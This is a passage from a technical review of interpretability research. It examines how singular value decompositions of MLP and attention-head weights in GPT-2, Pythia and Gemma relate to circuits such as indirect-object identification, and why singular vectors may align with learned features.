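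The speed advantage is believable, since SVD needs neither text nor training. Staying faithful to the original weights is also an advantage, but randomly rotated parts are equally faithful. Detector-effector units, like the masks, therefore need to be compared with a rotated basis.

### Splitting the matrix into blocks first

In their unreviewed preprint *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) question whether to decompose the whole matrix at once. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers and 9,216 neurons in each MLP. Their method divides the output matrix into blocks of usually 512 neurons and applies SVD to each block. Taking the two strongest directions from each of the 18 blocks gives 36 directions per layer.

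To compare the block directions with directions from the whole matrix, they measured how much of the layer's output on Wikipedia text lay along each direction. The score is the average share of the output's squared length along a direction, minus the share along a random direction. At layer 12, the block directions scored 0.122 and the whole-matrix directions scored 0.015. The gap was similar at most of the other depths they list, but in the last layer both scored 0.013.

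The blocks have an advantage in this comparison because their directions can overlap, which has little to do with finding better mechanisms. Directions from a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 1, and the average share of 36 directions can't exceed 0.028. Directions from different blocks can be nearly identical, and the score counts the same part of the output again for each one. If the 0.122 is an average over 36 directions, the shares add up to about 4.4, which is possible only if the directions overlap heavily.

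Suppose, as an extreme case, that a layer always writes along one vector. SVD of the whole matrix finds that vector once, and the other 35 directions score zero, so the average is 0.028. SVD of the blocks can find the same vector 18 times, which gives an average of 0.5 without finding anything new.

Manvi and Tajreen also ran a test that avoids this double counting. For each token, they chose the eight most useful block directions and measured how much of the output they could reconstruct together. At layer 12, the eight explained about 0.5 more of the output than random directions, and taking more than two directions from each block added nothing. However, they compared the blocks only with random directions here, so the test doesn't show whether the blocks beat whole-matrix SVD.

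The block boundaries are also arbitrary. Renumbering an MLP's neurons, and rearranging its matrices to match, doesn't change what the model does, but it puts different neurons in each block and so could change the directions. SVD of the whole matrix doesn't have this problem.

In their preprint, Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices they tested passed, but they set the pass marks themselves. Their program also tries several block sizes and keeps the best passing result. One check adds an output direction to the model's internal state and compares the resulting change in logits with the change predicted from the unembedding. A rank correlation of 0.05 is enough to pass, and matrices in the first six layers don't have to pass.

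The correlations are more useful than the pass rate. For MLP output directions, they were close to zero in the first six layers, between about 0.14 and 0.54 from layer 9 to layer 17, and about 0.91 in the last layer. A word list made from the weights is therefore a very poor guide to what an early MLP direction does to Gemma's predictions, and is reliable only near the end of the model. The same caution probably applies to direct contribution scores.

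The preprint also gives an example of the nonlinearity problem. Gemma's MLPs apply an "up" matrix and a "gate" matrix to the stream, pass the gate matrix's output through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two results. Directions from the raw up matrix failed the tests. They passed after Manvi and Tajreen scaled each neuron's weights by its average gate value on the text, or used a related correction. This makes the computation linear by treating the gate as constant. If a neuron's gate is 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.1, which doesn't match the gate's value on any token.

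### MLPs without the nonlinear function

One can also build a model whose MLP layers are easier to decompose. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) studies gated layers without the nonlinear function. Each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, $(x \cdot a_n)(x \cdot b_n)$. The layer is still not linear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but simple matrix algebra can describe it exactly.

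One first chooses an output direction, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular token. If $c_n$ is how strongly hidden unit $n$ writes along it, the layer's total output in that direction is

$$\sum_n c_n (x \cdot a_n)(x \cdot b_n) = x\,Q\,x^\top$$

The matrix $Q$ describes how each pair of inputs combines to affect the chosen output. It can always be made symmetric without changing the result, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output then becomes

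$$x\,Q\,x^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i (x \cdot e_i)^2$$

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no interaction between them, which is exactly what the singular directions of an ordinary MLP's input matrix lack.

For example, a single hidden unit that multiplies the first input by the second has eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. For the input (3, 1), they contribute 4 and −1, which add up to the correct product, 3. The decomposition is exact, but it splits the unit's single function, detecting that both inputs are present, into two squared terms, one subtracted from the other.

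The eigenvectors also depend on the chosen output direction, so they don't give one fixed list of parts for the whole layer. To avoid choosing a direction, Pearce and colleagues arrange the layer's weights as one large matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs. SVD of this matrix gives a set of output directions, each with its own $Q$ to decompose further.

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Only a few eigenvalues for each digit were large, and many of the strongest eigenvectors looked like parts of the digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar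 across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions), a useful check that the mask studies lack. But the clean pictures depended partly on adding noise during training. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the edges.

A stricter test used a task whose answer the researchers already knew. The network had to output "true" if an image closely resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and "false" otherwise. The decomposition found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a real computation from weights alone. However, the task suits the method unusually well, because squaring a dot product gives the same result for a pattern and its negative, which is nearly what the task requires.

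The results for language models are less complete. Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after a word such as "not". They also found that a few eigenvectors often approximated an output feature well. But they took the input and output features from sparse autoencoders and used the weights only to explain how those features combine.

The method doesn't work directly on GPT-2 or Gemma, because both have nonlinear functions in their MLPs. Developers would have to train new models with bilinear layers, which seems to hurt performance only a little. In Pearce and colleagues' comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss with equal training time and a slightly higher loss with equal data. For existing models, researchers can instead use training to find a way to split the weights. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters* does this by training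 for parts that preserve the model's behavior even when many of them are removed.

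## How do attention heads pass signals along singular directions?

On IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers away from "John" through the residual stream, the only link between the two groups. An S-inhibition head adds a vector to the stream at the last token, and a name-mover in a later layer reads the stream there when it computes its attention scores. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and describe three forms. In query composition, the earlier head changes the vector at the position the later head is updating, as the S-inhibition heads do. In key composition, it changes the vector at a position the later head may attend to, which is how previous-token heads help induction heads. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies, as duplicate-token heads do for the S-inhibition heads.

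### Composition scores

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a way to measure composition from the weights alone. For an earlier head's OV matrix $A$ and a later head's matrix $B$, the composition score is

$$CS(A, B) = \frac{\lVert AB \rVert_F}{\lVert A \rVert_F \, \lVert B \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $B$ is the later head's QK matrix for query composition, the transpose of that matrix for key composition, and the OV matrix for value composition. The score is high when the strong output directions of $A$ line up with the strong input directions of $B$.

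The score worked on toy models, but *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

SVD helps explain the noise. For a single singular direction of $A$, the strength $\sigma_k$ and input vector $u_k$ cancel, and the score becomes $c_k = \lVert v_k B \rVert / \lVert B \rVert_F$. The score for the whole matrix is then a kind of average over the directions:

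$$CS(A, B)^2 = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \, c_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

A random direction in a 768-dimensional stream scores about 0.036. Suppose 63 of a head's directions score 0.036, one scores 0.3, and all are equally strong. The whole matrix scores only 0.052, which is hard to distinguish from the small variation in scores between unrelated heads. If the direction that carries the signal has a small singular value, it contributes even less to the matrix's score.

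Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each direction separately. They number directions from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest direction in head 8.6. In query composition with name-mover 9.9, this direction scored five standard deviations above the average for its head. The other S-inhibition heads also each had a dominant direction. In value composition, two directions of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out, and they separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well on long sequences of random tokens. Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small, has one known S-inhibition head, and it also relies mainly on one direction.

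Key composition gave no such result. The previous-token head 4.11 supplies information to induction head 5.5, but none of its directions stood out.

### The channel from S-inhibition heads to name-movers

To test whether the model uses these directions, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. They measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring direction of a single S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, but removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

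The reverse experiment kept only one direction in each S-inhibition head. The attention difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the highest-scoring direction, and to 0.04 when it was the direction with the largest singular value. So a small part of each head's output carries much of the signal, and it isn't the part with the largest singular value.

One experiment tested what the signal represents by replacing a head's entire output with a multiple of one output vector $v_k$. For direction 8.10.1, a positive or negative multiple determined which name head 9.9 attended to less. One sign reduced its attention to the first name in the prompt and the other reduced its attention to the second, whichever name was repeated. Random heads, and a direction from a different kind of head, didn't have this effect.

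A signed position signal could explain how the name-mover heads choose between the two names, which the labels for those heads' own directions leave out. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding, from altering the S-inhibition heads' outputs, that position mattered more than the name itself. The weaker signal, about which name is repeated, may travel along other directions that Merullo and colleagues didn't examine.

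Edits like this can produce the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, so Merullo and colleagues also copied the signal between pairs of nearly identical IOI prompts. Copying it removed 97.5% of the logit gap and changed the prediction to the other name 35% of the time. A vector found by gradient descent, which they cite for comparison, removed 111.5% of the gap and changed 45.1% of predictions. The singular directions come close to this without optimisation. When Wang and colleagues swapped the position signal in the full outputs of all four heads, the gap fell by 128%. The prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that a few directions carry most of the position signal.

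### Choosing an item from a longer list

If the channel carries a position, it might also help the model choose among more than two items. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a task they call Laundry List. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects.

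Changing one direction could make head 9.9 attend only to the first or last object. The next experiment varied three directions at once, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, over every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. Most combinations fell into clear regions, each making head 9.9 attend to the object at a particular place in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

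Next, they set the three directions to a point in the region for the correct answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This shows that GPT-2 can often produce the right object when it receives the right position signal. The edit requires knowing where the answer is, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model.

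Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's trouble with long lists to crowding in this three-dimensional space. Crowding may explain why the edit helps less as lists grow. But the unmodified model already fails on about half of the four-object prompts, when the regions are still clear, so something else must cause many of its errors. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't move around the space well enough on its own.

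The S-inhibition heads have a similar role in ordinary text. In web documents, they were most active in lists, where they attended from a comma to earlier items, and in other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. IOI and Laundry List therefore seem to use the same function.

### Finding connections without running the model

Merullo and colleagues could find much of the known IOI circuit from composition scores alone, starting from direction 7.9.6. They also searched for unknown connections to head 9.9. Direction 8.3.0, from a head outside the known circuit, had the highest score.

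Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. It attends to "pork" much more after "I see the pork. I am eating" than after "I see the pork. I am drinking". Across similar prompts, its average attention was about 35% for likely objects and 5% for unlikely ones. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0's output vector to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the same words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied a lot between examples.

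On IOI prompts, removing 8.3.0 changed the attention difference between the names by less than 0.01. A high composition score therefore shows that a signal can pass between two heads, but not that a given task uses it.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object to composition scores for a different reason. Because the score weights each direction by its singular value, a few strong directions can dominate it. Their alternative ignores singular values and compares the 64-dimensional space that the earlier head can write to with the 64-dimensional space that the later head's queries, keys or values read from:

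$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the two spaces share 10 mutually perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the projection kernel is 10. For two random spaces in GPT-2 small, it averages about 5.3.

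In a two-layer model, the kernel identified both previous-token heads that feed the main induction head, while the composition score identified only one. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 highest-scoring connections for each type of composition. The kernel's list included connections from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover 9.6 and backup name-movers 10.1 and 10.6, and from previous-token heads to induction heads. The composition score's list included 30 heads with no known role and 16 with a known role. For value composition, though, the kernel's list was hard to interpret, and only one connection joined two heads with known roles.

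The two measures agree closely, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures differ on the pairs that matter most. But part of the drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair included because it scores high on one measure will often score lower on the other, which weakens the correlation even between similar measures.

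The kernel and single-direction scores suit different kinds of connection. One perfectly aligned direction adds at most 1 to the kernel's baseline of about 5.3, so the kernel could easily miss a connection that uses only one or a few directions. It detects broad overlap more easily, which may be why it links head 4.11 to induction heads when Merullo and colleagues found no single direction that did. An induction head has to recognise which token came before, and representing a token's identity probably takes many directions.

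### Tracing the signals on one prompt

Both measures give the same result for every prompt, since they use only the weights. The tracing method that Franco and Crovella published in 2024 starts instead from a single attention decision and works backwards:

1. Choose a head that puts more than half of its attention on one token, other than the first token of the prompt.
2. Split the attention score into the contributions of the head's 64 singular directions, and discard the largest set of contributions that adds up to zero or less. If the contributions were 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3, this would discard the last four and keep 12 and 7.
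3. Measure how much every earlier head wrote along the remaining directions, using the vectors $u_k$ at the current position and $v_k$ at the attended position.
4. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total.
5. If any of these heads also puts more than half of its attention on one token, repeat the process from there.

For an earlier head that writes $o$ at the current position, the amount in step 3 is

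$$\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k} \; (o \cdot u_k)$$

where $S$ is the set of directions kept in step 2. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two positions. The whole trace needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

Step 2 makes a large difference. When Franco and Crovella traced name-movers 9.9 and 10.0 using all 64 directions, many earlier heads had high scores and the known connections weren't visible. With only the selected directions, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name-movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

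The trace covered 256 IOI prompts and started from the three name-movers. The connections that appeared in more than 170 prompts involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known IOI heads that such a trace could reach. The other ten heads might be errors or real parts of the circuit that Wang and colleagues missed. One head new to the circuit, 2.8, attends to the verb and feeds into heads 4.11 and 8.6, and removing its signals affects the model's answers. The trace also shows heads in the first layer adding information to "Mary" that the name-movers use later. The original circuit leaves out this step.

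To test individual connections, the researchers changed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions. Subtracting this part usually reduced the logit gap between the names, and adding a second copy usually increased it. The edits typically changed the stream vector's length by less than 1%, and they hardly changed its direction. As a control, the researchers made the same edits along directions of the later head that step 2 had discarded. This comparison supports their selection of directions, but not the choice of SVD over a rotated basis, because the control directions are also singular directions.

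Name-mover 9.6 was an exception. Removing a signal only from the input to 9.6 made the head attend less to "Mary", as expected, but increased the model's preference for "Mary". Removing the signal where the earlier head wrote it, so that other heads lost it too, had the normal effect. A traced signal can therefore explain a head's attention without showing whether that attention helps the model answer correctly.

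### What the causal guarantee covers

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, give the method a stronger justification and claim a "provable causal relationship" between the signals and attention. For each case where a head attends to a token, they look for a small set of earlier components and a small set of directions such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written along those directions.

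Relative attention is positive for any token that gets more than an equal share of a head's attention, and it is a sum of contributions from components and directions. If some of these contributions add up to a token's entire relative attention, removing them guarantees that the token no longer gets more than an equal share.

This improves on a set of directions chosen by a rule of thumb, but the guarantee covers only where one head attends, not the model's answer. It doesn't show that every item in the set is necessary. It would also hold for a rotated basis, since the contributions would still add up to the same total. The case for SVD is that the sets are small, which needs a separate explanation.

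Many items in the sets were unnecessary. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced a revised method, ACC++, that considers each pair of a component and a direction separately. It ranks the pairs by their effect on the actual attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The table compares the average size of the circuits each method finds for a single prompt.

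| Task | Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gendered pronouns | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Gendered pronouns | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
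| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, so the counts must treat a component at different token positions as separate nodes.

The smaller circuits still account for the attention decisions under the new method's own criterion. Most of their signals use only one singular direction, which is much easier to label than a group of 12. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write a short description of each signal and judge whether it fitted. By their test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description passes if it fits text with a strong signal reliably more often than it fits random text. It also isn't encouraging that the share was lowest in Gemma, the largest of the three models.

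The circuits are also incomplete at every MLP layer, because ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it.

### Control signals

The 2025 study also describes control signals, which cause attention sinks, the tokens (usually the first in the prompt) that take up a head's spare attention. On IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella report that the control signal is at the attended token in GPT-2 and at the current token in Gemma-2 2B. Heads in GPT-2 would then be responding to a signal on the first token, while in Gemma a signal on the current token would direct attention to the sink. They also report surprising coordination, with these signals acting across many heads.

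Ahmad and colleagues found that the strongest QK direction picks out the first token in all six of the GPT-2 heads they labelled. If those directions all read the same signal, they are parts of one model-wide mechanism, and counting each as a separate subfunction of its head would overstate how many different jobs the heads do.

### Do different signals enter a head through different directions?

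A head with several subfunctions should receive different signals through different directions. Head 9.9 looks like a good candidate because it can receive a position signal from the S-inhibition heads and a signal about plausible next words from head 8.3. But Merullo and colleagues split only the earlier heads into directions and left the QK matrix of 9.9 whole, so the two signals could still enter 9.9 through the same direction and add up.

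ACC++ splits the receiving head. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in which the correct name comes first ("Mary and John … John") or second ("John and Mary … John"). In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated cleanly into two groups by name order. Most heads received similar signals in both groups, but the signals reaching head 9.9 at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions. According to the signal descriptions, four heads marked the correct name as the "second item in a parallel pair" when it came second, while 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first.

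Franco and colleagues interpret these as distinct mechanisms for finding the name. A simpler explanation for the opposite signals at the last token is that the S-inhibition heads write a position signal whose sign depends on which name is repeated. Both signs would then serve one function, and both could enter head 9.9 through the same direction.

The grouping compares circuits by the connections they share and the singular directions those connections use, and it ignores signs. A change of sign therefore can't account for the whole difference between the two groups. They must differ in which heads are connected, which directions those connections use, or both, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

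Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, even though the model largely reused the same components for all four languages. This suggests that the same heads receive some signals through language-specific directions. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree, though this is based on only six language pairs. The language-specific directions may still serve a single function, such as finding the right name in both French and English.

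## Why would singular vectors line up with the features a head uses?

Both the masks and the signal traces rely on the assumption that a head's singular directions are related to the features it reads. It isn't obvious why they should be, since a language model learns by predicting the next token, and that objective doesn't involve singular vectors. Features also don't have to be perpendicular to one another, as singular vectors do.

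Suppose a head should attend when the current token has feature $a_1$ and the other token has a matching feature $b_1$, and also when they have $a_2$ and $b_2$. A simple QK matrix for this is $a_1b_1^\top + a_2b_2^\top$. If all four vectors have length 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as do $b_1$ and $b_2$, then neither of the matrix's singular directions matches a feature. The first pairs the average of $a_1$ and $a_2$ with the average of $b_1$ and $b_2$, and has a singular value of 1.5. The second pairs $a_1 - a_2$ with $b_1 - b_2$, and has a singular value of 0.5. SVD rescales all of these vectors to length 1.

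Training does put some pressure on the singular values. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows how this penalty limits the singular values of a product of two matrices:

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert W_Q \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K \rVert_F^2\right)$$

Weight decay therefore favours QK matrices with only a few large singular values. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) finds a similar tendency in gradient-based training with no penalty on the weights. This tendency may explain why a head would use few directions, but not why those directions would match features, because the sum of the singular values doesn't depend on where the singular vectors point.

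Franco and Crovella note in their 2024 study that, among all rank-1 matrices $uv^\top$ of the same size, the one that gives a pair of vectors $x$ and $y$ the highest score has $u$ along $x$ and $v$ along $y$. A head that must attend when one token contains $x$ and the other contains $y$ therefore produces the highest score for a given weight size by aligning a pair of singular vectors with $x$ and $y$. Real tokens contain many features at once, though, so this argument needs testing.

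### A toy model with known features

We don't know a language model's true feature vectors, so we can't compare singular vectors with them directly. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, a 2026 study by Gabriel Franco, Carson Loughridge and Mark Crovella, starts with a toy model in which both are known. Each feature has its own vector $w_i$. On any input, a feature is either absent or present with a random strength $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and a token's vector is the sum $\sum_i f_i w_i$.

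The model learns two tasks at once. An autoencoder has to recover every feature's strength from the token's vector $r$, which it estimates as $\max(0,\, w_i \cdot r + b_i)$ with a learned bias $b_i$. An attention head has to attend to tokens according to target scores that the researchers choose:

$$\text{target score} = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i\, g_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the current token, $g_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the other token, and $T_{ij}$ is how much that pair of features should raise the score. The loss adds the autoencoder's error to a multiple of the head's error. Training adjusts both the feature vectors and the head's weights, so the feature vectors can change to reduce the head's error.

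Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, one per dimension, and the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that had to attend whenever the current token had feature 0 and the other token had feature 1. After training, its QK matrix had a single large singular value, with $u$ along $w_0$ and $v$ along $w_1$. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which left the remaining 18 to share eight dimensions.

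In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs, with target values falling steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the targets.

The most important pairs lined up first. In a run with 20 features, 10 dimensions and four pairs, $w_0$ hardly moved, and the strongest singular vector reached its final position beside it around step 1,500. The next singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then $w_1$ moved abruptly. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate mathematical theory of one attention head and finds a compatible result, that the head learns the parts of the target one after another when the target's singular values follow a power law.

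The alignment held across changes in the number of features, the size of the head, the random seed and the weight on the attention task. It broke down once each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens (the default was 52%), because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the model to learn them. Many features in real text are surely much rarer than 4%, though language models also train on far more data.

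### What the theorems prove

The study's first theorem covers a head with one pair to detect. Write $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for the features that can occur in the current token and $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for those that can occur in the other token, and suppose the head should attend when $a_1$ meets $b_1$. The feature vectors stay fixed. After training, the QK matrix has rank 1, with singular vectors

$$u_1 \propto C_a^{-1} a_1, \qquad v_1 \propto C_b^{-1} b_1, \qquad \text{where } C_a = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top$$

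and $C_b$ is the same sum for the other token's features. These matrices, the feature covariances, describe how the features spread over the available dimensions.

For example, if two features in two dimensions are $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the formula gives $u_1 = (0.8, -0.6)$. This singular vector is a good detector for $a_1$ because it is perpendicular to $a_2$, but it isn't the same direction as $a_1$, since their cosine similarity is only 0.8.

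If the features spread evenly in all directions, $C_a$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $u_1$ points exactly along $a_1$. The features don't have to be perpendicular. In the earlier example of superposition, the features A, B and C are at 120 degrees to each other and spread evenly over their two dimensions, so a head that looks only for A would have a singular vector exactly along A.

The proof covers less than this summary suggests. The intended target is a score of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but a QK matrix usually can't meet it exactly when there are more features than dimensions. The proof instead uses a "teacher" head whose matrix already has the form in the theorem, and shows that a head trained to match the teacher must end up with the same matrix. This is a sensible substitute because the teacher's matrix is the least-squares fit to the intended scores.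 But the covariance formula comes from the choice of teacher, and a head trained on the intended target could learn a different matrix.

When a head has several pairs to detect, the features it uses must be roughly perpendicular to one another, in addition to the even spread. Otherwise, SVD will blend pairs that overlap, as it did with $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the start of this section. The features were roughly perpendicular in the toy model, and the researchers suggest that they moved apart because this reduced the autoencoder's error.

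The supporting theorem assumes that the head's weights are fixed, that a second pair of features can move, and that the loss includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(b_1 \cdot b_2)^2$ for overlap with the first pair. If some arrangement fits the attention targets as well as possible and also makes $b_2$ perpendicular to $b_1$, then the best solution must make them perpendicular too. This is almost true by definition, because the loss penalises any overlap.

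The penalty also differs from the autoencoder's loss. It squares the dot product, so it treats two opposite vectors as overlapping completely, but the autoencoder produced opposite pairs on its own. The attention task therefore probably helps to push the features apart. If another feature points opposite to $w_0$, its presence in a token cancels the signal the head detects.

It is unclear how far this applies to a language model, which has no autoencoder loss and has many heads reading the same stream. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads used just three pairs of features, there would be 864 features, too many to all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. Heads could share features, though, or the arrangement could change from layer to layer. The researchers say they studied only one head and don't know how a whole model divides its singular vectors among features.

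### Unevenly spread features

Features in real models are far from evenly spread. To measure this, the researchers took the 24,576 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in each layer of GPT-2 small and computed

$$C = \frac{N}{D}(I + E)$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of dimensions. The size of $E$ (its largest stretching effect) is zero for an even spread. In GPT-2 it ranged from about 10 to 55, depending on the layer. A value of 10 means that the features are 11 times as concentrated along one direction as they are on average.

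A further theorem guarantees approximate alignment when the spread is slightly uneven, but it doesn't help here. If both tokens' features are equally uneven, the theorem no longer guarantees any alignment once the size of $E$ exceeds about 0.11.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment that started with 20 evenly spread features in 10 dimensions. Eight of these features formed the pairs the head had to detect and were already perpendicular. The researchers stretched the whole set along one random direction, froze the features, and trained only the head. Even when the unevenness was near the highest level in GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

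That is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems, because each feature's score is its best match among all ten singular vectors on its side. A random set of ten perpendicular vectors would score about 0.61. Stretching also pulls the features towards one another. At an unevenness of 50, a feature that starts with 10% of its squared length along the stretched direction ends up with 85%. One singular vector near that direction could then be the best match for several features, and we couldn't tell this from the score.

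The experiment supports the covariance formula, which implies that multiplying a singular vector by $C$ recovers the feature. This correction clearly improved the match. In the two-dimensional example, $C_a$ turns $(0.8, -0.6)$ into $(0.8, 0)$, which points along $a_1$. Researchers could try the same correction in a language model, using a sparse autoencoder to estimate $C$.

### From alignment to sparse attention

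Alignment has a consequence that researchers can check without knowing any features. Replacing each token's vector with its sum of features turns the attention score into

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \Big(\sum_i f_i \, (w_i \cdot u_k)\Big)\Big(\sum_j g_j \, (v_k \cdot w_j)\Big)$$

If each feature the head uses lies along one singular vector and is nearly perpendicular to everything else, most of these dot products are close to zero. A term is large only when the current token has the feature that matches $u_k$ and the other token has the feature that matches $v_k$. When only a few such pairs are present, a few terms should make up nearly all of the score, a pattern called sparse attention decomposition.

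Because of the softmax, the prediction applies to relative attention, a measure Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025. Relative attention is a token's score minus the mean score of the other tokens. It is always positive when a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. In that case, the exponential of the token's score exceeds the average exponential, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must be above average.

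The reverse isn't true. If three tokens have scores of 1, 3 and −10 going into the softmax, the first has a relative attention of 4.5 but gets only 12% of the attention. Relative attention measures how far a token's score is above the average of the other scores, and here the −10 pulls that average down to −3.5 even though one of the other tokens scores 3.

The toy model behaved as predicted. Late in training, when the input contained one relevant pair of features, one singular direction supplied almost all of the relative attention, and its contribution rose and fell with the strength of the features. When no relevant pair was present, the contributions stayed spread across the singular directions.

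### Sparsity in Pythia and GPT-2

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout training. They ran one IOI prompt, about Simon and Andrew working at a restaurant, through these copies and examined 12 heads that earlier work had placed in the circuit. With $c_k$ for the contribution of direction $k$ and $n$ for the number of directions, their measure of sparsity was

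$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2}$$

$S$ is 1 if all contributions have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is non-zero. The average of $S$ over the 12 heads fell during training, much as it had in the toy model. Some heads remained less sparse than others.

Pythia rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the effective QK matrix depends on the distance between two tokens. When the researchers added such rotations to the toy model, the features still lined up with the singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero. Franco and colleagues later found a way to apply the rotations to the token vectors instead, so that each head has a single QK matrix.

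The second measure is the smallest number of contributions that add up to at least the full relative attention. In Pythia, this number fell over training to between 1 and 4 for a typical head. In trained GPT-2 small, its average over 128 IOI prompts with different names, objects and templates was small for most heads. Franco and Crovella had earlier found similar results outside IOI, when they applied nearly the same count to attention scores in GPT-2 on the openings of 256 unrelated passages.

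To check whether a few large singular values alone produced the pattern, the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors of the Pythia heads, kept the singular values unchanged, and recalculated $S$. It no longer fell over training, so the singular values alone can't explain the fall.

This rotation test still doesn't provide the control that the mask experiments lacked. Rotating the vectors while keeping the singular values fixed produces a different QK matrix, and there is no particular reason to expect the rotated head to attend to the token in question. The sparsity may have vanished because the head no longer detected anything.

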